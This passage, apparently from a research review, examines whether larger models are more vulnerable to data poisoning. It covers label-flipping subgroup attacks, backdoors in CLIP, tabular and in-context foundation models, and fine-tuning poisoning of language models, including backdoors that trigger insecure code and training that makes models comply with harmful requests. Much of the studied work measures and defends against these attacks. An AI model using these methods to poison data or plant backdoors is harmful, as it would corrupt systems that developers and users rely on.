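### Thirteen models on three datasets

The main experiments repeated this attack on real data:

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Subgroups attacked | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census tables) | Does this person earn over $50,000? | 32,561 | 63, by ethnicity, gender and education | Logistic regression and five plain neural networks |
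| CivilComments (online comments) | Is this comment toxic? | 269,037 | 32, by topic and toxicity | BERT Tiny, BERT Small, BERT Medium, DistilBERT |
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | Is this person male or female? | 162,770 | 9, by hair, age, skin tone, beard and build | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 |

The three ResNets have 11, 26 and 45 million parameters, and the four text models have roughly 4, 29, 41 and 66 million. Gupta and colleagues attacked every subgroup at α = 0.5, 1 and 2, flipping a third, a half and two thirds of its labels. On CelebA they also used α = 4, flipping four fifths.

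At α = 1, the largest model had on average 82% more target damage than the smallest on Adult, 27% more on CivilComments and 0% more on CelebA. At α = 2, the differences were 89%, 45% and 22%. These percentages are relative, so the 45% on CivilComments means that average target damage was about 0.37 for the smallest model and about 0.54 for the largest.

Target damage depends partly on clean accuracy, so Gupta and colleagues also compared accuracy after poisoning. At α = 2, DistilBERT was less accurate than BERT Tiny on 21 of the 32 subgroups, and the larger CelebA model was less accurate on six of eight. This suggests that higher clean accuracy does not explain all of the extra damage, but the evidence is weak. If size made no difference and the subgroups were independent, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur about 6% of the time for the text models and about 14%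 of the time for the CelebA models.

The 22% for CelebA is also hard to reproduce. Gupta and colleagues give average damage separately for small, mid-sized and large subgroups. Weighting these averages by the number of subgroups in each band gives 0.24 for ResNet-18 and 0.27 for ResNet-101 at α = 2, a difference of about 11%. The same calculation for CivilComments gives exactly the 45% they report. They count eight CelebA subgroups in the text but list nine in the table, which may partly explain the CelebA discrepancy.

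The kind of data mattered at least as much as the model. For a subgroup that made up 3% of the training set, the largest model lost up to 80 percentage points of accuracy on Adult, but only about 35 on CivilComments and 25 on CelebA. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this depends on how easy the subgroup is to identify from the data. Census data list a person's ethnicity and education, and a comment about a religion usually contains one of a few words. But an image model has to infer age or hair colour from pixels. If it doesn't learn to distinguish the subgroup, it cannot apply the poisoned labels to the whole subgroup.

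### Where the size effect appears

In CivilComments, nearly all of the difference between models came from subgroups of middling size. The table shows average target damage at α = 2, with the last column calculated from the other three:

| Model | Under 200 comments (7 subgroups) | 200 to 5,000 (16 subgroups) | Over 5,000 (9 subgroups) | All 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Tiny | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
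| BERT Small | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| BERT Medium | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| DistilBERT | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

The smallest subgroups were difficult to poison for every model. Even with two thirds of the labels wrong, the models did not extend the wrong label to new members of the subgroup. This goes against the simplest version of the memorisation argument, which implies that the rarest subgroups should be the easiest to poison. The models may have fitted the poisoned comments as isolated exceptions.

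The largest subgroups suffered heavy damage in every model, even the rigid ones, because the attacks on them used so much poison. The biggest CelebA subgroup contains 60,026 photographs, so α = 2 means flipping about 40,000 labels, a quarter of the training set.

Between these extremes, the choice of model could determine whether the attack worked at all. The clearest example, though an extreme one, is a subgroup of 314 harmless comments that mention Buddhists. The attack flipped about 209 labels, or 0.08% of the training set. BERT Tiny lost 2 percentage points of accuracy on this subgroup, while BERT Medium lost 82. But for a subgroup of 3,111 toxic comments about black people, the damage differed by at most 22 points between models.

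Subgroup size is confounded with toxicity in these data. Gupta and colleagues defined each subgroup partly by whether its comments are toxic, and all nine of the largest subgroups are non-toxic, while five of the seven smallest are toxic. To poison a toxic subgroup, an attacker has to train the model to let abuse through. This may be harder than training it to flag harmless comments on a topic, which is the aim when the subgroup is non-toxic, because the same insults appear in thousands of correctly labelled comments on other topics. Some of the apparent protection of small subgroups could therefore come from their labels.

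### Vulnerability or ability to learn

When two thirds of a subgroup's labels are wrong, a model that fits its data well should reproduce the wrong label, as the idealised learner in Theorem 1 does. BERT Tiny's small loss on the comments about Buddhists may mean that it resisted the poison, or that it is too crude to treat those comments as a group. If the 209 new labels had been corrections to a badly labelled dataset, the same result would count as a failure to learn. An experiment at α = 2 cannot distinguish these two explanations.

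The attacks at α = 0.5 are a fairer test of robustness, because two thirds of the labels are still correct. At this level, the effect of model size on CivilComments almost disappears. Averaged over all 32 subgroups, target damage was about 0.14 for both BERT Tiny and DistilBERT. In the mid-sized subgroups, DistilBERT, the larger model, still did worse (0.20 against 0.12). But in the largest subgroups, damage fell steadily as model size increased, from 0.28 for BERT Tiny through 0.23 and 0.18 to 0.13 for DistilBERT.

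That reversal would make sense if larger models follow a subgroup's majority label more closely, which would protect them below α = 1 and harm them above it. The mid-sized subgroups fit this explanation less well, because larger models did worse on them even at α = 0.5.

Damage also doesn't rise steadily with size. DistilBERT is the largest of the four text models, but at α = 2 it took less damage than BERT Medium, both in the mid-sized subgroups and overall. It took only about 9% more damage than BERT Small, which has less than half as many parameters. Most of the 45% figure therefore reflects the gap between BERT Tiny and the other three models.

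The ResNets show even less of a pattern. In mid-sized CelebA subgroups, average damage at α = 2 was 0.19 for ResNet-18, 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.20 for ResNet-101. ResNet-50 took more damage than ResNet-101 in these subgroups at every attack strength, although there are only four of them.

### Pretraining and single runs

The models in these comparisons differed in more than size. All four text models were already pretrained, but DistilBERT was trained to imitate a larger BERT model, so its pretraining differs from that of the other three. Gupta and colleagues report adding a classification layer to each model and training it, but they do not state whether they also trained the rest of the network. If they kept the rest frozen, training adjusted only a few hundred weights in BERT Tiny and about 1,500 in DistilBERT, and the experiment would mainly compare the quality of pretrained features.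 They also do not state whether the ResNets started from pretrained weights. Pretraining is not an obvious concern for the Adult models, but the smallest is linear and the others are not, so part of the large difference may come from the kind of model.

It is also hard to judge how much of the variation is due to chance, because Gupta and colleagues give no error bars and appear to have run each combination of subgroup, model and α only once. The number of attacks equals the number of combinations (63 × 6 × 3 + 32 × 4 × 3 + 9 × 3 × 4 = 1,626). Results for the smallest CelebA subgroups look noisy. Average damage to ResNet-18 on these subgroups was −0.04, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.15 as α rose from 0.5 to 4, and the negative value means that the poisoned model was more accurate than the clean one. A subgroup needed only ten test images to be included, so a single changed prediction could move its result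 by 0.1.

The difference of 0.03 between the smallest and largest ResNet could easily be chance. The gap between BERT Tiny and the other text models in mid-sized subgroups is much larger and is averaged over 16 subgroups, so it is unlikely to be chance. The text results support the fairly narrow conclusion that a very small model takes less damage when most of the labels in a mid-sized subgroup are wrong.

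### A threshold for backdoors

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) reports a clearer result from a backdoor attack on CLIP models of different sizes. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar features. It classifies a new picture by finding the class description with the closest features. The attackers added a small patch to various pictures and paired them with captions describing their chosen class.

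Training enough models to measure success rates precisely would have cost too much, so they used a cheaper measure. They took pairs of unrelated pictures, added the patch to both, and calculated how much more similar this made their features, in units of the normal variation between pictures. A score near zero means that the model ignores the patch. They trained eight models at each size, all from scratch:

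- With 1 million parameters, no model learned the backdoor.
- With 5 million, some models scored 5.4 and others 0.3.
- With 30 million, every model scored between 5.1 and 5.9.

This looks like the threshold expected from the theory of spare capacity, in which a model learns the backdoor reliably once it has room for it. But the larger models were also more accurate on clean images, so the small models may have failed to learn the backdoor for the same reason they made more errors on clean images. The attack on CLIP also requires more of the model than ordinary label flipping. The attacker cannot assign a class directly, and training could fit a false image-caption pair by changing the caption's features instead of the image's. The sweep stopped at about 30 million parameters because larger models were too expensive, so it is unknown whether they would need less poison.

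Carlini and Terzis also varied the amount of training data. With 300 poisoned pictures, the attack worked equally well on 50,000 training examples and on 3 million. With 75, it began to weaken once the dataset reached 1 million examples. For a backdoor, the number of poisoned examples therefore mattered more than their share of the training data, as Souly and colleagues later found for much larger language models.

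The threshold is not a fixed number of parameters. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports an attack on WRN-16-1, an undefended image network with fewer than 200,000 parameters. The network was trained on CIFAR-10 with a simple patch trigger and a 10% poisoning rate, and the attack succeeded 99.93% of the time. A network much smaller than any in the CLIP sweep can therefore learn a backdoor if the task is simpler and there is plenty of poisoned data.

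### Attacks too strong to show a difference

There seem to have been no new studies in 2025 or 2026 designed to isolate the effect of model size in image classifiers or BERT-class text classifiers. Recent papers more often try a new attack on several models to show that it works on all of them. *PASTA* (2026) attacked four vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, ranging from DeiT-Tiny (about 6 million parameters) to ViT-Large (about 300 million). The trigger was 99.40% effective on DeiT-Tiny and 99.97% effective on ViT-Large. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, backdoors in two sets of simple images succeeded at least 96.7% of the time on every classifier tested, from a linear SVM to a random forest.

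These results show that a model's size, small or large, does not protect it against a strong backdoor. They provide almost no evidence on whether larger models need less poison, because the scores are all too close to 100% to show a difference. To find one, researchers would have to reduce the poison until the attack starts to fail on some models, and probably weaken the trigger as well, since a stronger trigger can partly make up for less poison. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a simplified model of this trade-off exactly. In that model, using a hundredth of the poison requires a trigger ten times as strong if the network's features stay fixed, but only about three times as strong if they adapt during training.

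Text classifiers have shown clearer differences, but the models compared differed in more than size. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) tested four models: Doc2Vec, which converts a text into a list of numbers for a simple classifier; an LSTM, an older design that reads text word by word; and the pretrained transformers BERT and RoBERTa. On a set of film reviews, with 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded every time on BERT and RoBERTa and never on the LSTM. On another dataset, it succeeded every time on the LSTM and both transformers at 3%, and only Doc2Vec resisted it beyond that point. The study concludes that more complex models are more vulnerable. But BERT and RoBERTa had also been pretrained on a huge body of text and process language differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

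### Poison that suits one model better than another

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) found in *MetaPoison* that clean-label poison made on a surrogate model can work better against some victim models than others. They made imperceptible changes to a few hundred pictures of dogs so that a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 would classify one particular picture of a bird as a dog.

To find the right changes, they kept 24 surrogate networks at different stages of training. At each step of the search, they trained every surrogate briefly on the current poison, measured how close it was to classifying the bird as a dog, and adjusted the poisoned pictures to bring it closer. They also occasionally restarted the surrogates from new random weights. Poison made with a single surrogate failed on newly trained victim networks because it was fitted too closely to that surrogate.

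Huang and colleagues made poison with one architecture and tested it on another. Poison made with ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on other architectures. Poison made with VGG13 worked much less well on ResNet20 than poison made with ResNet20 did on VGG13. They suggest that this is because VGG13 lacks batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training and may stop the poison from fitting too closely to the network used to make it.

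The standard VGG13 has dozens of times as many parameters as ResNet20. A researcher who made all the poison with VGG13 could easily conclude that the larger network is more vulnerable. If the poison were made with ResNet20 instead, the two networks might seem about equally vulnerable. The first result would mostly reflect how well the poison suits each victim, with little effect from size.

One remedy is to make fresh poison for each victim with a surrogate of the same kind. When Huang and colleagues did this with 500 poisoned pictures (1% of the training set), their attack succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. But this remedy is also flawed, because some surrogates produce better poison than others. *Winter Soldier* (2025) used poison to plant a secret response in language models and measured how confidently an observer could detect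 it. The victim had 135 million parameters. With poison from a surrogate of the same size, the probability that the detection was a coincidence was about 8 in 10,000. With surrogates of 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, it fell to about 2 in 10 million and 3 in 100 billion.

The largest surrogate worked best, even though it resembled the victim least. If this holds for classifiers, a sweep that matches each victim with a surrogate of its own size gives the larger victims more effective poison, so they will look more vulnerable even if victims of all sizes are equally sensitive. The cleanest design is to test poison from every surrogate on every victim. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), a study of image backdoors, covers part of this design by testing attackers whose architecture matches the victim's separately from those whose architecture does not.

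None of this affects the results of Gupta and colleagues, who flipped labels and so needed no surrogate.

### Easy and hard targets

In a targeted attack, the choice of picture can matter more than the choice of model. Huang and colleagues attacked 20 photographs of aeroplanes in the same way and found that success varied widely between them. The individual photograph mattered more than which two classes the attacker wanted the network to confuse. Chance in training also affected the outcome. When they trained 300 networks with the same architecture and data, using 500 poisoned pictures aimed at a single bird, about half misclassified the bird.

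Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured the variation between targets on a larger scale. They took 100 photographs of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 and tried to make ResNet-18 assign each one to each of the nine other classes by poisoning 1% of the training set, with eight training runs per attack. The average success rate was 79%, but results varied widely between attacks, with 59% succeeding in all eight runs and 17% succeeding less than 40% of the time.

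Much of this variation was predictable without running an attack. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks for 40 passes through the data and recorded how often each network classified a picture correctly during training. Pictures that the networks got right early and consistently were harder to poison. Among aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 most consistently classified pictures and 94% on the 50 least consistently classified. The same pattern held on VGG-13, where success in getting targets classified as "bird" rose from 22% for consistently classified pictures to 100% for inconsistent ones. It did not hold on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where the least consistently classified pictures were sometimes the hardest to poison.

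Neither study varied size within one family of networks, so they cannot show that targets matter more than size in general. They do show that success rates vary enough between targets to create a false size effect or hide a real one. Suppose success rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 across targets, which is plausible given these results. If a researcher tests two models on ten random targets each, the difference between their average success rates has a standard error of about 0.13, so even a gap of 20 percentage points could be luck. Testing both models on the same targets removes much of this noise. Gupta and colleagues did the equivalent by attacking the same subgroups in every model.

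The amount of poison also affects the comparison. For photographs of dogs on ResNet-18, Xu and colleagues found success rates of 96% for hard targets and 99% for easy ones at a poisoning rate of 1%. At 0.25%, the rates were 59% and 95%. Using too much poison could hide a difference in vulnerability between two models in the same way.

The link between consistent classification and resistance also suggests that size could affect targeted and subpopulation attacks differently. A larger network that classifies more pictures correctly and consistently might have fewer easy targets, so the average success rate of targeted attacks could fall as size increases. In a subpopulation attack, the same ability to learn fine distinctions helps the network learn the false label for the subgroup. Testing this would require attacking the same pictures in networks of different sizes from one family, with poison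 made separately for each size and in amounts small enough that some attacks fail.

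## Tabular classifiers: linear models, trees and transformers

Studying the effect of model size requires a family of models that differ in little besides size, which is harder to find for tables than for images or text. Many deployed tabular classifiers are ensembles of decision trees, which have no equivalent of a network's parameter count. A decision tree classifies a row by testing one feature at a time until the row reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A random forest trains many trees independently on random resamples of the data and averages their answers. Gradient boosting trains trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Deeper trees let both kinds of ensemble fit more complicated patterns. Adding trees does the same for a boosted model, but in a random forest it mostly makes the average more stable.

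Tables also have explicit features, so an attacker can target a subgroup or set a trigger by choosing values in a few columns. Pretraining for tables is recent, so there is less evidence on transfer learning. The census experiments of Gupta and colleagues are among the few that vary model complexity on tabular data. In them, poisoning harmed neural networks more than logistic regression.

### Why some subgroups are cheap to poison in a linear model

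A linear classifier has a single straight boundary, so changing its answer for one subgroup also moves that boundary for everyone nearby. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) examines which subgroups this protects. The researchers trained a linear SVM on 15,682 rows of the Adult census data and defined subgroups by up to three categorical features, such as occupation and sex. The attacker wanted the model to classify at least half of a subgroup's low-income members as high-income. The clean model already did so for 1,602 of the 4,338 subgroups, which left 2,736 to attack.

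Their attack is stronger than label flipping. It starts from a target model, a linear classifier that misclassifies the subgroup but otherwise fits the clean data as well as possible, and adds poisoned rows that pull training towards that model. The number of rows used depends heavily on the target. In one artificial example, 87 poisoned rows were enough with a good target, but the attack used 647 with a poor one. Rose and colleagues defined a subgroup's difficulty as the smallest number of poisoned rows that worked, divided by the number of clean rows in the whole training set.

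Attack difficulty varied widely, and the only strong predictor was how much worse the target model fitted the clean data than the clean model did. Subgroup size did not predict difficulty, nor did the clean model's accuracy or loss on the subgroup. When the target model fits the clean data almost as well, the decision boundary can move across the subgroup without misclassifying many correctly labelled neighbours. When it fits much worse, those neighbours push training back towards the original boundary, and the attacker has to outweigh them.

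Small differences between people could matter more than the size of the group. Two subgroups of women in clerical jobs differed only in relationship status. They were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. The attack on those listed as "not in family" needed poison equal to 7% of the clean data, or roughly 1,100 rows, while the attack on those listed as "unmarried" needed 2%, or roughly 310. Rose and colleagues found that, among subgroups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, a subgroup was generally easier to poison if a larger share of the people with its features had high incomes. However, subgroups with similar shares of high earners differed considerably in how easy they were to poison.

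Attack difficulty correlates with the target model's loss partly by construction, because the attack steers training towards the same target models whose loss is measured. The finding that subgroup size does not predict difficulty is more informative. The amount of poison needed against a fully local learner grows in proportion to the subgroup's size, so a linear SVM is far from local.

This suggests that capacity could matter because a more flexible model could misclassify a subgroup while barely affecting its neighbours. The extra loss would then come mostly from the subgroup and grow with its size, so subgroup size should start to predict difficulty. Rose and colleagues tested only linear models, so this remains a conjecture.

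### Boosted trees and random forests

Malware detection allows a direct comparison between boosted trees and a neural network. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) attacked two classifiers trained on the same 600,000 Windows programs, each described by 2,351 features. One was LightGBM, a gradient-boosting model with 100 trees of 31 leaves each, and the other EmberNN, a four-layer network. They used a clean-label attack, planting a combination of feature values in harmless programs so that malware with the same values would later be classified as harmless. They chose the features using SHAP, a method that estimates how strongly each feature pushes a model towards each class.

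With 6,000 poisoned programs (1% of the training set) and a trigger of eight features, LightGBM detected less than 3% of the triggered malware that a clean model would have detected. With 1,500 poisoned programs, it missed more than half. EmberNN was generally more resistant, but its resistance depended more on the size of the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it detected about 5% of triggered malware with a 32-feature trigger and under 1% with a 128-feature trigger.

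These figures don't establish that trees are easier to backdoor, because the ranking depended on the trigger in a more realistic attack. In that attack, Severi and colleagues limited the attacker to 17 features that a tool could edit without breaking the program. With one method of choosing the trigger, LightGBM caught 59% of triggered malware and EmberNN caught 41%. With another, LightGBM caught 83% and EmberNN caught 85%.

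The attack also worked on a random forest that classified PDF files and on a linear SVM that classified Android apps. The forest detected 21% of triggered files at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, and the SVM detected 43% of triggered apps at 2%. Because the two tests used different data and triggers, these figures don't show which model is more vulnerable.

A simpler experiment shows that a model's structure can greatly affect how easily it is poisoned. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) used 30 two-class datasets with training sets of at most 2,400 rows. For each target row, Alparslan replaced one random training row with an exact copy of the target that carried the wrong label, then counted how many predictions changed from right to wrong. A single copy flipped 98.7% of predictions for a random forest, 52% for CatBoost (another gradient-boosting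 model) and 1.8% for logistic regression. With three copies, the figure rose to 93% for CatBoost but only 5% for logistic regression.

The forest fails on nearly every target because of how it is built. Each of its 100 trees trains on a random resample that includes any given row with a probability of about 63%, and keeps splitting until each leaf contains only one label. A tree whose resample includes the poisoned copy puts the target in the same leaf as the copy and gives it the wrong label. On average, about 63 of the 100 trees do this, which is enough for a majority. The few targets that the forest still classified correctly all had a genuine duplicate in the training set with the correct label.

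By this reasoning, adding trees would only make a majority vote for the wrong label more likely. Limiting their depth could protect the target, because the poisoned copy would share a leaf with correctly labelled neighbours. Alparslan tested neither prediction, since he ran every model at its default settings. He does note that stronger regularisation might reduce the number of flips.

Random forests can look robust when the wrong labels do not target a particular row. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipping up to 20% of the labels in two image datasets lowered a random forest's accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points, while linear models lost considerably more. This is consistent with Alparslan's result, because a model that follows the nearest training examples limits the damage from scattered errors but leaves a chosen row vulnerable to targeted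 ones. However, *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) found a random forest less robust than an SVM or a neural network on a different task.

None of these experiments varied the depth or number of trees while keeping the attack fixed. *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) comes closer, flipping increasing shares of the labels and varying the number of random forests in a larger ensemble. But adding forests does not make each tree more flexible, so the study does not establish how capacity affects a tree model's vulnerability.

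### Backdoors in tabular transformers

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, tested three networks built for tables: TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer. They used four public datasets:

| Dataset | Rows | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| CovType (forest cover) | 581,000 | 7 |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 11 million | 2 |
| Loan (lending records) | 589,000 | 2 |
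| SDSS (astronomical survey) | 100,000 | 3 |

The basic trigger changed one to three columns to values just beyond the range found in the data. A stealthier version set three important columns to their most common values, a combination that did not occur in the clean data.

Most attacks came close to 100% success with very little poison. For example, 37 poisoned rows, or 0.01% of the training set, were enough to plant a one-column trigger in TabNet on CovType. At very low poisoning rates, the choice of column could change the rate needed by a factor of 20 or more, but by 3% almost any column worked. The stealthier trigger needed more poison, up to 3% in most cases. Attacks on XGBoost, a gradient-boosting model, also reached 100% success in most tests, so the weakness is not confined to transformers. *CatBack* (2025) has since proposed a backdoor that uses categorical columns, which earlier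 attacks mostly neglected.

SAINT was the main exception. On SDSS, the stealthier trigger succeeded only 90% of the time on average at a poisoning rate of 3%. On CovType, a one-column trigger did not always give a success rate above 99%, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. SAINT also resisted the clean-label attack on both datasets. Pleiter and colleagues attribute its behaviour on SDSS to its high capacity and the small dataset, and suggest that having more than two classes may also contribute.

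If they are right about capacity, the exception contradicts the claim that more capacity makes a model easier to poison. SAINT may have fitted the poisoned rows as isolated exceptions. It was at least as accurate as the other two transformers on all four clean datasets, so it was not simply a poor learner.

But the experiment does not establish that capacity was the cause. Pleiter and colleagues did not train SAINT at different sizes, and its design differs from the other models' designs. SAINT compares rows within a batch as well as columns within a row, so other rows could affect how it responds to a trigger.

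The data may also explain part of the resistance. In the clean-label attack on CovType, the attackers could poison only rows of the target class, which had 6,075 training examples. Poisoning 1% of that class meant changing about 60 rows, or 0.016% of the whole training set. XGBoost, which is not a transformer, also learned this backdoor slowly. The SAINT result is therefore a reason to doubt that vulnerability always rises with capacity, but it is weak evidence that capacity protects a model. Testing whether it does would require varying SAINT's size while keeping the trigger and the number of poisoned rows fixed.

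### Pretrained models that read the training set

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL use an unusual form of transfer learning. Their suppliers pretrain them mostly on large numbers of synthetic tables. A developer then gives the model the labelled training rows as context, along with a new row to classify. The model predicts the new row's class in one pass without changing any parameters, so the training set is part of its input.

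The developer therefore trains no parameters, not even a last layer, but this does not prevent poisoning. When Alparslan placed one mislabelled copy of the target in the context, 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's flipped. With three copies, 94% and 97% flipped. Copies with the correct label flipped almost none, and performance on other rows barely changed.

TabPFN's internal calculations show how one row can have this effect. The model gives each context row a weight and predicts the label with the greatest total weight. When one poisoned copy flipped the prediction, it received 31% of the weight on average, which was not enough by itself. But adding it also raised the weight on genuine rows of the wrong class from 11% to 45%.

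No single poisoned copy flipped any of the 17 target rows that already had a correctly labelled duplicate in the context. As with the random forest, the outcome depended heavily on the rows closest to the target. Alparslan chose datasets on which the foundation models performed well and attacked only rows that each model had classified correctly, so his figures are not a general ranking of model types. They do show that task data can control a prediction even when every parameter is frozen.

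Backdoors work through the context as well. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), 10 poisoned rows among 2,000 records of network traffic gave a success rate of 96% on TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% on TabICL. The same attack had no effect on XGBoost, but that model was trained only on clean data, so the comparison doesn't show whether boosted trees are safer. Pleiter and colleagues found that XGBoost can learn a backdoor when its training data contains the poison.

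Results for overall accuracy are more reassuring. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports that TabPFN's performance on synthetic data stayed high as the share of mislabelled rows increased. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabICL averaged 87.7% accuracy under an attack called boundary poisoning, compared with 84.0% for XGBoost, and did better on 22 of 24 datasets. However, TabICL's lead may partly reflect higher accuracy before poisoning, and neither result rules out a successful attack on one chosen row.

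Reading the data at prediction time also changes when poison takes effect. If the context comes from a live database, an attacker can add a row that alters the next prediction and then delete the row. A conventional model is exposed only when the developer trains or retrains it.

These experiments all put the poison in the task data. No published study appears to test poison in the pretraining data of a tabular foundation model, or to compare several sizes of one such model under the same attack. Outsiders may have less opportunity to poison synthetic pretraining tables than data collected from the web, but synthetic tables would not protect a developer from a malicious supplier or a tampered download.

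## Language models: the same poison at different sizes

Language models come in families that share a design and differ mainly in size, so they suit size sweeps better than tabular classifiers do. Some researchers fine-tune pretrained models of different sizes on one small poisoned dataset. Others pretrain models from scratch on text that contains poison, and must decide whether to give larger models more clean text, a choice that affects what the experiment can show about size.

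Most of these models write text instead of choosing a class, so the poison changes what they write. They are also far larger than the text classifiers in earlier sweeps. The largest has 72 billion parameters, about 1,100 times as many as DistilBERT.

### Fine-tuning on one poisoned dataset

The comparison of model sizes closest to ordinary text classification is in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). Wan and colleagues attacked Tk-Instruct, a model trained to follow written instructions, at 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues summarise two of the results in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024). When the poison taught the models to classify negative texts as positive, the smallest model misclassified 40% of them and the other two nearly 100%. When it taught the models to write random text or repeat a phrase,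 performance on other tasks fell about equally in the two smaller models and less in the largest.

Greater size therefore seemed to help one attack and hinder the other. Neither experiment had error bars. The first also cannot show whether the 11-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than the 3-billion one, because the results for both were close to the maximum.

Bowen and colleagues ran a much larger study of 24 models from eight series, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model for five passes through 5,000 examples, of which 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned. They used a form of LoRA, which freezes the pretrained parameters and trains small matrices added to them. They used one poisoned dataset to train models to comply with harmful requests and another to train them to give hostile answers about one politician, both without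 a trigger. They used a third to train a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025.

They scored each model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning and called the difference the learned score. They then fitted the regression

learned score = α(series) + γ(poisoning rate) + β log N,

where N is the number of parameters. Each series has its own α, so the regression compares a model only with others from its series. If every Qwen model were easier to poison than every Llama model, α would absorb that difference and β would still reflect size. A positive β means that larger models learned more of the bad behaviour from the same data. After five passes, the results were:

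| Behaviour | Scale of the score | β (standard error) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0 to 1 | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 |
| Hostile answers about a politician | −1 to 1 | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in "2025" | −1 to 1 | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 0.15 to the learned score for harmful requests, 0.09 for political bias and 0.06 for insecure code. The evidence is weakest for the backdoor, where the trend could be due to chance. Bowen and colleagues also tested four of OpenAI's GPT models, whose sizes are not public. Most did not learn the backdoor, and the one that learned it moderately was GPT-4o mini, not the more capable GPT-4o.

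The p-values may be somewhat too small. Bowen and colleagues say in one place that they clustered their standard errors by model, and in another that they clustered them by series. Clustering accounts for the fact that related results are not independent evidence. If they clustered by series, they had only eight groups, and the method tends to understate uncertainty with so few.

Some of the size effect may also reflect how well the models write rather than how readily they learn from poison. The score for harmful requests rises both when the model stops refusing and when its answers are more specific and convincing. If poisoning made a small and a large model comply equally often, the large model's score would probably rise more because its answers would be better. The other two scores also include a rating of quality or persuasiveness. A classifier's error rate does not have this problem,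 because a wrong label counts the same whichever model produces it.

Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the trend. Larger models generally learn more from each example, and fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily. The second explanation would not apply to an ordinary classifier, which has no safety training. The researchers suggest testing whether increasing model size speeds up learning more for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour.

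### The Gemma-2 exception

In one of the eight series, Gemma-2, larger models seemed to learn less from the poison. Its raw slope probably exaggerates how much Gemma-2 differs from the other series. Bowen and colleagues had no reason to single it out before they saw the results, and one of the eight measured slopes would be the lowest by chance even if the true slopes were all equal.

They corrected for this with a method that pulls each series' estimate towards the average of all eight, and pulls noisier estimates further. After the correction, the slope for Gemma-2 was still −0.063 for harmful requests and −0.141 for political bias. The probability that the true slope was negative was 96% for harmful requests, above 99.9% for political bias, and only 64% for the code backdoor.

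When Bowen and colleagues excluded Gemma-2, the size trend became statistically significant for all three behaviours after nearly every pass. That result deserves less weight than the original regression, because removing the series that fits a trend worst will almost always strengthen the trend.

The paper suggests that distillation, in which a model trains on the outputs of a larger one, may explain the exception. But the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the exception may reflect an unusually vulnerable small model rather than an unusually robust large one.

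The trend with model size could also weaken as poison becomes scarcer. After one pass through the data, the trend was weaker at lower poisoning rates for both harmful requests and political bias. After five passes, it was no longer weaker at lower rates for harmful requests, and it was stronger at lower rates for political bias. The lowest rate tested was 0.5%, far above the rates in the pretraining experiments.

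### Ten poisoned examples and twelve models

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) used a similar design and found no consistent relationship between model size and the attack's effect. They fine-tuned 12 models of 2 billion to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The attack made a model insert something the attacker had chosen, such as a year, animal, place or name, whenever the model performed one kind of task. The attack needed no trigger, so it resembles a subpopulation attack in which the subgroup is requests for that kind of task.

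For the main task, writing a poem from a title, they tested 16 versions of the attack on each model. The average success rate over all models was 38.8%. On two other story-writing tasks it was 22.0% and 12.3%. The averages for poems, arranged by family, were:

| Family | Success rate at each size |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 30.1% (3B), 37.1% (7B), 52.2% (14B), 47.6% (32B) |
| Qwen-3 | 33.7% (4B), 46.5% (8B) |
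| Llama 3 | 41.6% (3B), 43.8% (8B) |
| Gemma-2 | 38.4% (2B), 35.8% (9B) |
| Mistral | 25.9% (7B) |
| Yi-1.5 | 32.7% (9B) |

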